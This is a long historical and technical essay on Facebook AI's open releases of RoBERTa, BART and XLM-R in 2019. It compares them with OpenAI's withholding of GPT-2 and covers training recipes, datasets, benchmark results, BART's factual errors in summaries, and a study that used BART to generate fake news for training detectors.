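LeCun posted a joke on Twitter on 19 February, five days after OpenAI's announcement, and labelled it as trolling. He wrote that every new human could generate fake news, spread conspiracy theories and influence people, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?"

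LeCun's joke contains a serious argument, that people already lie in large numbers and nobody proposes to prevent them from existing. But OpenAI had worried about cost and scale. As Lowe pointed out in KDnuggets, machine-written fake text matters only in large quantities, since a person could otherwise write it. A baby takes years to learn to write and then produces one person's output, while a program can run on as many computers as its owner can afford. LeCun made the joke on his own account, five months before RoBERTa, and it would be a mistake to treat it as Facebook's release policy. But it appears to be the only public comment a Facebook AI leader made on the GPT-2 decision that year.

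In December, WIRED's Will Knight asked Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, about export controls on AI. Pesenti said that in his "personal opinion" they seemed very impractical (Knight, 2019). He added that restrictions on publishing or open-sourcing basic research could slow progress and make results harder to reproduce. He also said that researchers should keep considering how others might misapply their work and how to reduce those risks. Someone at OpenAI could have said much the same, and the question was about government controls, not a laboratory's decision to hold back its own model.

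Speaking for Facebook AI elsewhere in the interview, Pesenti said it tried to open-source most of the code it produced so that others could build on it. He also said Facebook had made new deepfakes, videos faked with AI, so that people could test ways of detecting them. This is the same idea as Howard's, that defenders need examples of what they are defending against.

In July, the month of RoBERTa's release, Pesenti told a conference that the rising cost of computation kept him up at night, VentureBeat (2019) reported. He also discussed the difficulty of spotting deepfakes and hate speech on Facebook. VentureBeat mentioned GPT-2 only as an example of how much carbon training large models can emit.

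Joelle Pineau, who worked at Facebook and McGill University, had the most developed argument for openness. Nature's *This AI researcher is trying to ward off a reproducibility crisis* (2019) described her campaign to get AI researchers to open their methods and code to scrutiny. Her own students had struggled to repeat another laboratory's results until they discovered that the original researchers had used what she called "creative manipulations". In a post on Facebook AI's website (Meta AI, 2019), she cited a survey of 400 algorithms presented at leading conferences, which found that only 6% of the presentations included the code. By 2019, 75% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, linked to their code, up from 50% the year before.

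Pineau's argument does not require anyone to publish weights, and a laboratory could follow most of her advice while keeping a dangerous model private. She wrote that nobody was demanding all of a company's proprietary code and data, and that a company could release partial code that people can read but not run. She praised PyTorch Hub, a Facebook collection of pretrained models, as a help to reproducibility, but she did not mention GPT-2 or misuse.

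Facebook also had commercial reasons to value this research. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, said he judged FAIR, the research laboratory, by its effect on Facebook's products. Pesenti named RoBERTa as one of four FAIR technologies that had made a big commercial difference, because it helped Facebook moderate hate speech and bullying automatically, according to Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* RoBERTa's usefulness to Facebook does not explain why the company released it openly.

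None of these statements connects RoBERTa, BART or XLM-R with the debate over GPT-2. Schroepfer and Antoine Bordes, who helped lead FAIR, do not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's decision. Facebook may have discussed the risks privately, or it may have followed the usual practice in the field. Its leaders' remarks do not show that it meant the releases as an answer to OpenAI or considered reading models safe.

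### Contacts between the companies

The two organisations were in touch, but Facebook did not take part in every public discussion. A few days after the announcement, Askell and Brundage debated the GPT-2 decision with Anandkumar and other critics in a live panel, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). The guest list includes nobody from Facebook.

OpenAI's November report thanks Myle Ott, a Facebook researcher who co-wrote the RoBERTa paper, for feedback on earlier drafts. OpenAI did not say what his feedback was about, but Ott had worked with Bakhtin and Gross on detecting machine-written text, which the report discusses at length.

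The companies also met through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. It co-hosted a discussion on publication norms with OpenAI in March and began a project on them in June. OpenAI's report names Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon among the members already trying out processes based on this work. A steering committee from the Partnership had helped the three companies design their Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises manipulated video.

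So Facebook was willing to take outside advice on releasing material that could deceive people, at least when it involved video. In its report, OpenAI does not say that Facebook used such a process for its language models. In August OpenAI said staged release and sharing with partners were likely to matter particularly for "powerful generative models", a description that fits GPT-2 much better than RoBERTa.

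### Where the companies went next

In 2022 Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, went further with text generators by releasing OPT-175B, which Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, described as an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2023 it released LLaMA, a group of language models, under a licence for non-commercial research. But it did not release the model or code for Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a two-second recording. The Stack reported that Meta cited the risk of misuse, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Meta was therefore not committed to publishing everything, though its decision about Voicebox is not evidence of what it thought about RoBERTa four years earlier.

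LeCun and Pineau have since left Meta and still argue for openness. Pineau, now at the AI company Cohere, did so on a podcast from Amii, a Canadian AI institute. In June 2026, LeCun compared American restrictions on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He said he supported safety but opposed blocking the spread of knowledge.

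By 2026 both OpenAI and Meta, as Facebook was now called, were publishing some models and restricting others. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. It still keeps its strongest models on hosted services, and in September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations. Meta has moved from Llama to a series called Muse. The Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that one of these models, Muse Glimmer, has open weights.

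## RoBERTa: an encoder released in full in July 2019

RoBERTa began as a check on other people's results. After Google published BERT in 2018, several laboratories announced models that beat it. Each used a new training method, but often also more text, some of it private, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the method. Liu and colleagues, ten researchers at Facebook AI and the University of Washington, kept BERT's network design and changed how they trained it. They concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and that with better training it could match or beat every model published since. The name stands for "robustly optimized BERT approach".

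### Changing the recipe

Google's software selected which tokens to hide before training began. It made ten copies of the text, each with different tokens hidden, and training took 40 passes, so the model trained on each copy four times. Liu and colleagues instead hid a fresh set of tokens every time a sequence came up. This made little difference on the smaller BERT. The score on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the question-answering test in which some questions have no answer, rose from 78.3 to 78.7, while accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, fell from 84.3% to 84.0%. The team adopted the change anyway because it was more efficient and they expected it to matter more in longer runs.

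They also dropped BERT's other exercise, predicting whether two passages followed one another in the source. Devlin and his colleagues at Google had reported that BERT did worse without it, but Facebook's version did slightly better, scoring 79.1 on SQuAD 2.0 instead of 78.7. Liu and colleagues suggested that Google's researchers may have removed the exercise but kept giving the model pairs of passages. Facebook's researchers filled each input with up to 512 tokens of consecutive sentences.

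The researchers also increased the batch size, the number of sequences the model processes between adjustments to its weights. Google had used batches of 256 and made a million adjustments. With batches of about 8,000, processing the same amount of text takes only 31,000 adjustments. In a direct comparison, the larger batches improved perplexity on unseen text from 3.99 to 3.77, while accuracy on MNLI barely changed. Batches of 2,000 did slightly better, but the researchers chose 8,000 because larger batches are easier to divide among many processors.

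The researchers also replaced BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens with GPT-2's 50,000. In early experiments this made the model slightly worse at some tasks, but they wanted a scheme that could encode any text. The bigger vocabulary adds about 15 million weights to the smaller model and 20 million to the larger one. This largely explains why RoBERTa's two models, with 125 and 355 million weights, are a little bigger than BERT's.

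### More text, more steps

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues used the larger BERT design. They first trained it on BERT's mixture of books and Wikipedia, then on ten times as much text, and then for longer. The table compares the results with the published scores for BERT and XLNet, the strongest rival at the time.

| Model | Text | Sequences per batch | Steps | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI (%) |
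|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13GB | 256 | 1,000,000 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | 16GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | 8,000 | 300,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | 8,000 | 500,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| XLNet | 126GB | 2,000 | 500,000 | 88.8 | 89.8 |

F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. The 13GB and 16GB datasets contain the same books and encyclopaedia articles, and their sizes probably differ because each team cleaned the text differently.

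Most of the gain on SQuAD 2.0, 5.5 points out of 7.6, came before the researchers added any new text. They took this as evidence for their design choices. But the model had already trained on 800 million sequences (100,000 batches of 8,000), about three times BERT's 256 million, so part of the gain may have come from longer training. Ten times as much text then added only 0.4 points, and five times as many steps added another 1.7. Even after 500,000 steps the model did not seem to be overfitting, and the researchers thought it would probably improve with more training.

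On 25 July 2019, RoBERTa averaged 88.5 on GLUE, effectively a tie with XLNet's 88.4. It set new records on four of GLUE's nine tests, with an entry that combined five to seven fine-tuned models for each test. The tie mattered because XLNet used a more complicated training objective, while RoBERTa used BERT's masked language modelling, an ordinary fill-in-the-blank exercise. Liu and colleagues noted that the rival methods might also improve with more tuning, so the result shows that masked language modelling was competitive but not that it was the best method.

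RoBERTa had a clearer lead on RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese middle and high-school students. It answered 83.2% correctly, compared with 81.7% for XLNet and 72.0% for BERT. In a post of 14 August, Facebook AI (2019) wrote that RoBERTa and several other models had passed the human baseline on GLUE, so it was launching a harder set of tasks, SuperGLUE, with New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. RoBERTa beat every other system on SuperGLUE but remained well behind people on many of the tasks.

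All of these tests measure reading. Liu and colleagues did not test how well RoBERTa could write, and such a test would have suited it poorly because it was trained to fill in missing words.

### Text gathered to copy GPT-2

RoBERTa's 160GB of English training text came from five corpora (large collections of text). In *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (January 2020), Aßenmacher and Heumann rated how easily other people could obtain each corpus.

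| Corpus | Size | Available to others in January 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus and English Wikipedia | 16GB | Wikipedia yes, the books no |
| CC-News | 76GB | Only instructions for collecting it |
| OpenWebText | 38GB | Yes |
| Stories | 31GB | Yes |

OpenWebText exists because OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training data, a collection called WebText. OpenAI had built WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. According to *WebText Background*, a history written for OpenWebText2, a later version of the corpus, OpenAI also removed Wikipedia pages and duplicates and did not disclose all of its cleaning rules.

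Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then master's students at Brown University, followed the same steps as closely as they could. They collected the links from Reddit, downloaded the pages and extracted the text. They used fastText, a Facebook language tool, to remove pages that weren't in English, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021). Then they removed near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens, which left 8,013,769 documents, close to the 8 million pages OpenAI had reported for GPT-2. In *OpenWebText Corpus*, Gokaslan and Cohen (2019) hoped the dataset would encourage "further work into reproducing GPT-2", and they later trained a copy of the model themselves.

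The imitation of WebText was inexact. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they could not determine whether their filters matched OpenAI's. OpenAI later published a sample of WebText that included texts as short as 40 tokens, which the team's filter would have removed.

A dataset that two students built to reproduce a text generator helped to train Facebook's encoder. Liu and colleagues described it as an open-source recreation of WebText. In a footnote, which is the closest the paper comes to the dispute over GPT-2, they added that they and their institutions were "not in any way affiliated" with the dataset's creation. They attached no such disclaimer to the other corpora and did not explain this one. They may have been worried about copyright in millions of web pages, or wanted to distance themselves from an attempt to get around OpenAI's decision.

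OpenWebText became far more popular later. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, from February into April 2023, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan told the university that it had become a standard because OpenAI never released the original. OpenAI's caution about the data had limited effect because a usable substitute was public within months.

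Facebook's researchers collected CC-News themselves, gathering 63 million English news articles published between September 2016 and February 2019. They noted that it was similar to RealNews, the dataset used to train Grover to generate news articles. They used CC-News to train RoBERTa, an encoder designed to analyze text rather than generate it.

Meta later reused some of RoBERTa's training data to build a text generator. *OPT* (2022), the paper on that model, lists RoBERTa's book and story collections among the training data, along with a version of CC-News extended to September 2021. Meta again used GPT-2's tokeniser. RoBERTa was an encoder because of its network design and training objective, so a laboratory that wanted a generator could reuse almost everything else, including the text and the tokeniser.

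### What anyone could download

Facebook published both sizes of RoBERTa at once, along with a copy of the larger one already fine-tuned on MNLI. An early version of the download page linked to all three files when Liu and colleagues still described the paper as "coming 7/28". A programmer could load any of them with one line of code. In the page's example, the fine-tuned copy classifies "Roberta is a heavily optimized version of BERT" and "Roberta is not very optimized" as a contradiction.

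Facebook released the code as part of fairseq, its library for building models that process sequences such as sentences. The code covered pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so a user could pretrain a new model from scratch or continue pretraining Facebook's weights on other text, such as medical records or forum posts. The page carried no warning about use, and users didn't have to apply for access or describe a project.

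Facebook also changed fairseq's licence that month, from a BSD licence with an additional grant of patent rights to an MIT licence. Facebook AI Research listed the change alongside the release of RoBERTa under July 2019, and stated that the new licence covered the pretrained models as well as the code. An MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material, provided they keep the copyright notice. The BSD licence was similarly permissive, so the change did little to make misuse easier or harder. OpenAI's research partners, by contrast, could not use GPT-2 commercially or pass it on.

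The release did not include the training text. Facebook did not publish CC-News, and BookCorpus was no longer available from the researchers who had made it. *GLM* (2021), a paper on a later language model, shows how this affected people who wanted to repeat RoBERTa's pretraining. By then Stories was no longer available either, so the GLM team left it out. They also used another group's version of CC-News and replaced OpenWebText with its larger successor. Their dataset was 158GB, close to Facebook's total, but the text was not the same.

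These gaps mattered to anyone who wanted to check RoBERTa's training data or find out why it worked, but much less to anyone who only wanted to use the finished model, including for misuse.

The weights have also remained available, although Facebook AI no longer exists as it did in 2019. In 2026 Hugging Face still offered them on a page that its own staff maintain for "historical" Facebook AI models.

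### "Thanks to Google's open release"

Facebook announced RoBERTa on 29 July 2019. Facebook AI (2019) wrote that the study had been possible "thanks to Google's open release" of BERT, and presented this as an example of how AI researchers build on one another's work. It said it looked forward to seeing what the wider community would do with the model and code. The August post repeated the point about BERT and credited the field's rapid progress partly to shared code and benchmarks.

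This is a good argument for publishing methods but a weaker one for publishing weights. Liu and colleagues rewrote BERT in fairseq and pretrained their models from scratch, so they seem to have needed Google's description of the method more than its trained model. Published weights help people who cannot afford to do the pretraining themselves. Facebook's first run alone, of 100,000 steps, took about a day on 1,024 Nvidia V100 processors, and few universities could have matched that.

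Liu and colleagues did not discuss misuse in their paper, and Facebook AI did not raise it in either post. In the August post, the company did list finding and removing harmful content among the uses of language technology, and it noted that SuperGLUE included a test for gender bias. Neither point concerned what a hostile person might do with the weights, since the first was about a problem the models could help solve and the second was about the models' own mistakes.

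VentureBeat's article on RoBERTa (2019) named GPT-2 as one of the year's other large language models and mentioned the cost and carbon footprint of training, but it did not mention misuse either.

It was probably normal in the field not to discuss misuse. The papers on BERT and XLNet do not appear to discuss it either, although two papers are too few to show a pattern. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, did not require authors to write about the wider impact of their work until 2020. When Aßenmacher and Heumann compared RoBERTa, GPT-2 and six other pretrained models, they complained that researchers shared too little of their training data.

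The silence is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Facebook had judged encoders safe. But at least one of the researchers almost certainly knew about the debate. Myle Ott, one of four authors credited with contributing equally to the RoBERTa paper, later commented on drafts of OpenAI's November report.

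## BART: a text-writing model released in full

BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, like Google's larger T5. It shares RoBERTa's training text, tokeniser and batch size but, unlike RoBERTa, is designed to generate text. Facebook AI published it just as freely. If Facebook AI had released RoBERTa without a warning because it considered models that don't generate text harmless, some hesitation over BART would have been natural.

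### Repairing damaged text

BART learns by restoring damaged text. Lewis and colleagues tried five kinds of damage. The simplest were replacing random tokens with blanks, as in BERT, and deleting tokens without marking the gaps. They also tried starting the document at a random point. For the final model, they combined the other two, text infilling and sentence shuffling.

In text infilling, the training software picks stretches of text and replaces each one with a single blank, however long it is. It draws the length k of each stretch from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3:

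P(k) = 3ᵏ · e⁻³ / k!

About 45% of the stretches are two or three tokens long, and about 8% have six tokens or more. Another 5% have length zero, so the software inserts a blank where nothing is missing. For example, if the software removes "to Dover was" from "The ferry to Dover was late because of fog", the encoder receives "The ferry", one blank, and "late because of fog". The decoder must then produce the whole original sentence. BERT gets one blank for every missing token, but BART has to predict how many tokens are missing as well as what they are.

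Sentence shuffling puts the sentences of a document in random order. It works poorly on its own. A model trained only this way had a perplexity of 41.87 on long answers to questions, compared with 24.26 for one trained only on infilling. Adding shuffling to infilling clearly helped on only one dataset, but Lewis and colleagues kept it because they expected a larger model to learn more from it. They hid 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled all the sentences, and trained for 500,000 steps.

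BART was trained to generate text, but it did almost as well as RoBERTa on tests of language understanding. It scored 89.2 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with RoBERTa's 89.4, and 89.9% on MNLI, compared with 90.2%.

BART's design does not limit it to summarising. Its decoder writes from left to right, as GPT-2 does, and anyone with the weights could fine-tune it on empty inputs. Lewis and colleagues note that when all its input is destroyed, BART "is equivalent to a language model" such as GPT-2. They were describing how general their training method is, and the BART they published was trained with 70% of each document still visible.

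### What it could write

BART's best results were in summarising news. They were measured with ROUGE, which scores how much of its wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, BART beat the previous best system by about six points on each of three versions of ROUGE. On a second dataset, from CNN and the Daily Mail, it led by less than one point on the most basic version. BART therefore made the most progress where a summary needs new wording. On that basic version, copying the first three sentences of an article scores 16.3 on XSum, against BART's 45.1, and 40.4 on the CNN and Daily Mail dataset, against BART's 44.2.

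BART also set records in dialogue and in long answers to questions. In the dialogue test, a model has to reply in character, given the conversation so far and a short description of its persona. BART's perplexity on human replies was 11.85, compared with 17.51 for the best earlier system. On ELI5, where a model writes long answers to open questions using supporting documents, BART gained 1.2 ROUGE points. Lewis and colleagues still considered the dataset challenging because the question only weakly determines the answer.

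ELI5 was also BART's worst task in the researchers' comparison of smaller models trained on the same text. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

| Task | Plain left-to-right model | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers (ELI5) | 21.40 | 24.17 |
| Dialogue | 11.51 | 11.12 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 7.00 | 6.62 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 6.56 | 5.41 |

On average, the left-to-right model gave each correct token about 13% more probability than BART did on ELI5, but BART gave each correct token about 21% more on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Lewis and colleagues concluded that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output. A likely reason is that during pretraining BART's decoder could find most of each document in the encoder's output, while a left-to-right model had only the earlier words to continue from.

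Writing thousands of forum posts from scratch constrains the output even less than ELI5 does, so a model like GPT-2 was probably the better tool for that purpose. But the difference in perplexity is modest, and perplexity does not measure whether a text would convince anyone.

People who mass-produce text also often start from an existing message. In the net neutrality case that worried Zelikman, somebody wanted one opinion worded in thousands of different ways. Rewriting a text is much closer to summarising than to free writing, so BART's weakness would matter less. Lewis and colleagues did not test this. Facebook did treat rewriting as a normal use of language models, since Facebook Research added pretrained paraphrasing models to the next version of fairseq.

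### The Fijian coral

Lewis and colleagues also examined some summaries by hand. They took WikiNews articles newer than BART's training text, removed the first sentence of each, and had the XSum version of BART summarise the rest. They printed five examples.

One article described researchers' finding that where fish were plentiful on reefs off Fiji, they ate algae and seaweed off the corals, which seemed to make the corals more resistant to a bacterium associated with bleaching. BART wrote that fisheries off Fiji were protecting reefs from the effects of global warming, "according to a study in the journal Science". Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the article does not support the attribution to *Science*, the only unsupported claim they report.

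The rest of that summary is doubtful too. Fisheries catch fish, so they would presumably leave fewer to eat the algae. In the printed excerpt, the fish protect the coral from algae, and warming is mentioned only as something else that may weaken the coral's defences. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless praised the link to global warming as a difficult inference.

Two of the other examples contain errors that the paper does not mention. BART called Anne Sacoolas a US diplomat, but the article describes her as a diplomat's wife. It also wrote that a power company had cut off power to millions of customers, but the excerpt gives the number as nearly 800,000. The paper prints only excerpts, so the full article might support the larger number.

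The invented journal is a small mistake, but it makes the claim look better sourced than it is, and a reader would need the original article to notice it. Lewis and colleagues called the output "generally factually accurate" and treated the mistake as a flaw in its quality. Their paper does not discuss misuse.

### Two sizes and no warnings

Facebook published the BART paper in October 2019, and Facebook AI Research listed the release of the weights and code under November, without giving a day. That same month, OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, which had almost four times as many weights as the larger BART model.

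On the download page, Lewis and colleagues offer a base model with 140 million weights, a large one with 400 million, and three versions of the large model fine-tuned on MNLI, XSum, and the CNN and Daily Mail articles respectively. Users can summarise news with the last two without doing any training. The surviving page is a later copy, so some of these files may have been added after November. BART is released under the MIT licence, as is RoBERTa.

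The documentation consists of test scores and instructions for programmers. In one example, the user enters "The cat" and "on the", each followed by a blank, and the base model's suggestions include "The cat was on the ground" and "The cat sleeps on the couch". BART can therefore write short pieces of text straight after download. The page has no advice about misuse or invented facts, although the paper had reported an example of an invented fact.

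Facebook's team also did not write a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. Hugging Face's *BART (large-sized model), fine-tuned on CNN Daily Mail* notes this and explains that Hugging Face's staff wrote the card instead. BART's release looks routine, like RoBERTa's, even though BART writes text. This makes it harder to believe that Facebook published RoBERTa without comment because it was an encoder.

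### How often BART made things up

In April 2020, BART's first author, Mike Lewis, co-wrote a more critical assessment of summarising models, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) wrote that "frequent factual inconsistencies" limited the models' practical use. They had people judge the factual correctness of 239 of BART's XSum summaries and compared the judgements with automatic scores. One version of ROUGE, on which BART had gained nearly six points, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relation.

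ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. As Wang and colleagues point out, inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning but changes almost none of its wording. BART's large gain on XSum is therefore very weak evidence that its summaries were true.

In *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), two annotators checked 150 of BART's XSum summaries and found that 58.7% contained at least one claim that was not in the article and that they could not verify on Wikipedia. For PEGASUS, a newer model pretrained on more text, the figure was 44.0%. Because the sample was small, BART's figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and the annotators' initial agreement was limited.

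Cao and Wang counted true background knowledge separately. One of BART's summaries mentioned "Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The article did not give Rooney's first name, but "Wayne" was correct, and BART had assigned it a probability of 0.92. The annotators marked "Manchester City" as an error, and BART had assigned its first token a probability of only 0.10. Low probabilities can therefore help find invented details, though a person reading the summary does not see the probabilities.

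In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) counted 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles.

| What the annotators found | Share of names, dates and numbers |
|---|---|
| The article supports it | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
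| In the article, but BART misrepresented it | 1.9% |

The two results are fairly close, although 14.8% looks much better than 58.7%. Each summary had about 3.5 such details, so if 14.8% of them were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 43% of the summaries would contain at least one error. Cao and Wang also counted errors that did not involve names, dates or numbers.

Part of the problem comes from XSum. Its creators used the first sentence of each news article as the summary and the rest as the text to summarise. Wang and colleagues noticed that the first sentence often contains facts missing from the rest, such as people's first names. A model fine-tuned on thousands of these pairs learns to add details that are not in the input. This may be why the summary of the coral story mentions *Science*.

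Other summarisers had similar trouble with XSum. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), PEGASUS and another fine-tuned model averaged 0.57 and 0.58 for faithfulness on XSum, but 0.97 and 0.94 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where 1 is perfect. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cited several studies in which about 30% of leading models' summaries had such problems. So BART's 58.7% is a poor estimate of how often it would err on other kinds of text.

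Later models did better, at least partly because they needed less of this fine-tuning. A 52-billion-weight Anthropic model scored 0.70 on XSum with only five examples. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave GPT-3 only a description of the task. Its summaries did not have the same problem with facts, and people strongly preferred them to those of fine-tuned models.

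The systems of 2025 and 2026 are far stronger still, and the trend up to 2023 suggests that they make fewer such errors. The size of the drop is uncertain, because a fair comparison with BART would need the same articles and the same rules for counting errors. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, describes a test in which a model reads an article and a summary and answers whether the article supports the summary. The test uses 1,250 XSum summaries from a study published in 2020. It measures how well a model detects unsupported claims, but not how well it avoids them in its own summaries.

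Invented details mainly harm people who use a summariser in good faith and those who read the summaries. OpenAI's main fear in 2019 was deliberate deception, and the evidence on that risk comes from researchers who made BART-type models produce falsehoods on purpose.

### Fake news for training detectors

Cao and Wang made false summaries to train a model to avoid writing them. They took human-written summaries, blanked out a name, and used BART, without fine-tuning it, to fill the gap. In one example, BART changed the place where a rare owl was found from Flintshire to "a field in South Yorkshire".

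Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, did something similar with news articles to train better detectors. They first studied about 40 misleading articles written by people. More than 55% mixed false claims with true ones, and usually only one or two claims were false. Earlier generators such as Grover fabricated most of an article's content, so detectors trained on their output had been trained on a different kind of fake news.

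Their method began with a genuine article from a trustworthy newspaper or agency. A program picked out the most important sentence and removed it, and BART wrote a replacement that fitted the surrounding text. A replacement that merely rephrases the original is not disinformation, so the researchers used the MNLI version of RoBERTa to check. If RoBERTa estimated a high probability that the new sentence followed from the old one, BART received a low reward:

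reward = −P(the original sentence implies the new one)

One of Facebook's reading models in effect helped train BART, its writing model, to produce falsehoods. During training, BART produced two sentences for each gap, one by random sampling and one by always taking the most likely token. If the sampled sentence received the higher reward, training made it more probable; if it received the lower one, training made it less probable. This reduced the share of replacements implied by the original from 7.8% to 3.2%.

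The researchers then added propaganda to some of the articles. In one version of a report on clashes in Cairo's Tahrir Square, BART added a casualty figure and attributed it to Egypt's president. In another, "clashes" became "deadly clashes". Crowd workers looked for evidence in reliable news sources, and the researchers kept only sentences that the workers judged inaccurate. The finished dataset had 2,256 articles, half of them fake.

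They tested detectors on real-world articles from two fact-checking websites, PolitiFact and Snopes. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random fake article as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 50%. A RoBERTa detector trained on the new dataset, with fakes generated by BART, scored 65.3% on PolitiFact's articles, compared with 57.7% when trained on Grover's. On the Snopes articles it improved from 48.4% to 53.0%, but it was still barely better than guessing there and not reliable on either site.

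The researchers also had Grover replace a single sentence, and the same detector's score on PolitiFact fell to 49.7%. They thought this was because Grover writes from left to right, so its sentence often did not fit the text that followed. BART's encoder processes the text on both sides of the gap. This design made BART weaker at free writing but better suited to placing one lie in an otherwise accurate article, which is closer to what human propagandists do.

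This was a controlled experiment by skilled researchers and does not show that anyone used BART in a real campaign. Readers also rated the articles only slightly more plausible than Grover's, at 2.25 versus 2.15 out of 3.

Huang and McKeown published their dataset and detectors but withheld the generator because they feared people would use it for political gain or to spread false medical information. A competent programmer could still rebuild it, since Facebook had already made BART and RoBERTa public and the paper describes the method in detail. OpenAI's critics had made the same objection to the withholding of GPT-2 in 2019. Withholding the generator did, however, prevent people without those skills from downloading a finished tool.

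## XLM-R: one encoder for a hundred languages, and its use in judging speech

XLM-R, the last of Facebook's three models, is an encoder like RoBERTa, but it handles 100 languages instead of one. It analyzes text rather than generating it, so it would be a poor tool for writing fake news. One obvious use for it is deciding whether a post breaks a rule. Facebook wanted to use it to find hate speech, though a censor might want to use it to find dissent.

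Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) presented XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. Four of the ten authors had also worked on RoBERTa. Conneau posted the paper on 5 November 2019, the day OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, and updated its results in April 2020.

### Text in a hundred languages

Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM, two earlier multilingual encoders, were trained on Wikipedia text in about 100 languages. But Wikipedia is tiny in many languages. For XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues used CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, taking one snapshot for English and twelve for every other language. Software identified the language of each page and filtered out low-quality text. This left about 2.5TB of text, and the rarer languages had roughly a hundred times as much as in Wikipedia.

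The amounts of text were still very unequal. English had 301GiB (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), Swahili had 1.6GiB, and seven languages, including Assamese and Oromo, had only about 0.1GiB each. In the researchers' experience, a model like BERT usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes to learn a language, which is more than any of those seven had.

If the software had picked training examples in proportion to the text available, the model would have had very little practice in Swahili. The researchers therefore flattened the proportions. If nᵢ is the amount of text in language i, the software picks that language with probability

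pᵢ = nᵢᵅ / (n₁ᵅ + n₂ᵅ + … + n₁₀₀ᵅ)

With α = 1, each language gets its natural share, and with α = 0 they all get the same. The researchers chose 0.3. English had about 188 times as much text as Swahili, but 188 to the power of 0.3 is only 4.8, so the model trained on about five English examples for every Swahili one. A given Swahili page therefore came up about 39 times as often as a given English page. These figures are approximate because they are based on gigabytes, while the researchers counted sentences. In their tests, raising α helped English and French and hurt Swahili and Urdu, while lowering it did the opposite.

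XLM-R also needs no label identifying a text's language, which the researchers expected to help with posts that mix languages. They also trained it on Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu written in Latin letters, as many people type them online. Both choices suit social media posts more than encyclopaedia articles.

### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first, because what the model learns from one language improves its performance in related ones. After a while, too many languages share the same weights, and performance falls in all of them. Conneau and colleagues called this the "curse of multilinguality". They tested it on XNLI, which uses the same task as MNLI, judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, but in 15 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially in the rarer languages. But a model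 trained on 100 languages scored 67.7% overall, compared with 71.8% for one trained on 7.

A larger network helps. When the researchers widened the 30-language model, it performed as well as the 7-language model, but an even wider model for 100 languages still did worse. They thought its vocabulary was too small for so many languages.

XLM-R therefore has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, five times the size of RoBERTa's. Its larger version has 550 million weights and RoBERTa's has 355 million, but the larger vocabulary accounts for the whole difference. Each token needs 1,024 weights, so the 200,000 extra tokens add about 205 million. The rest of the network is the same size as RoBERTa's and has to handle 99 more languages.

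Facebook made up for some of this with more training. XLM-R processed about 12 billion sequences, three times as many as RoBERTa in its longest run, on 500 Nvidia V100 processors. It averaged 91.8 on the English tests in GLUE, against RoBERTa's 92.8.

### English labels, Swahili answers

Building a classifier requires labelled examples, which are scarce in most languages. XLM-R lets a developer train a classifier on labelled English examples and use it in other languages.

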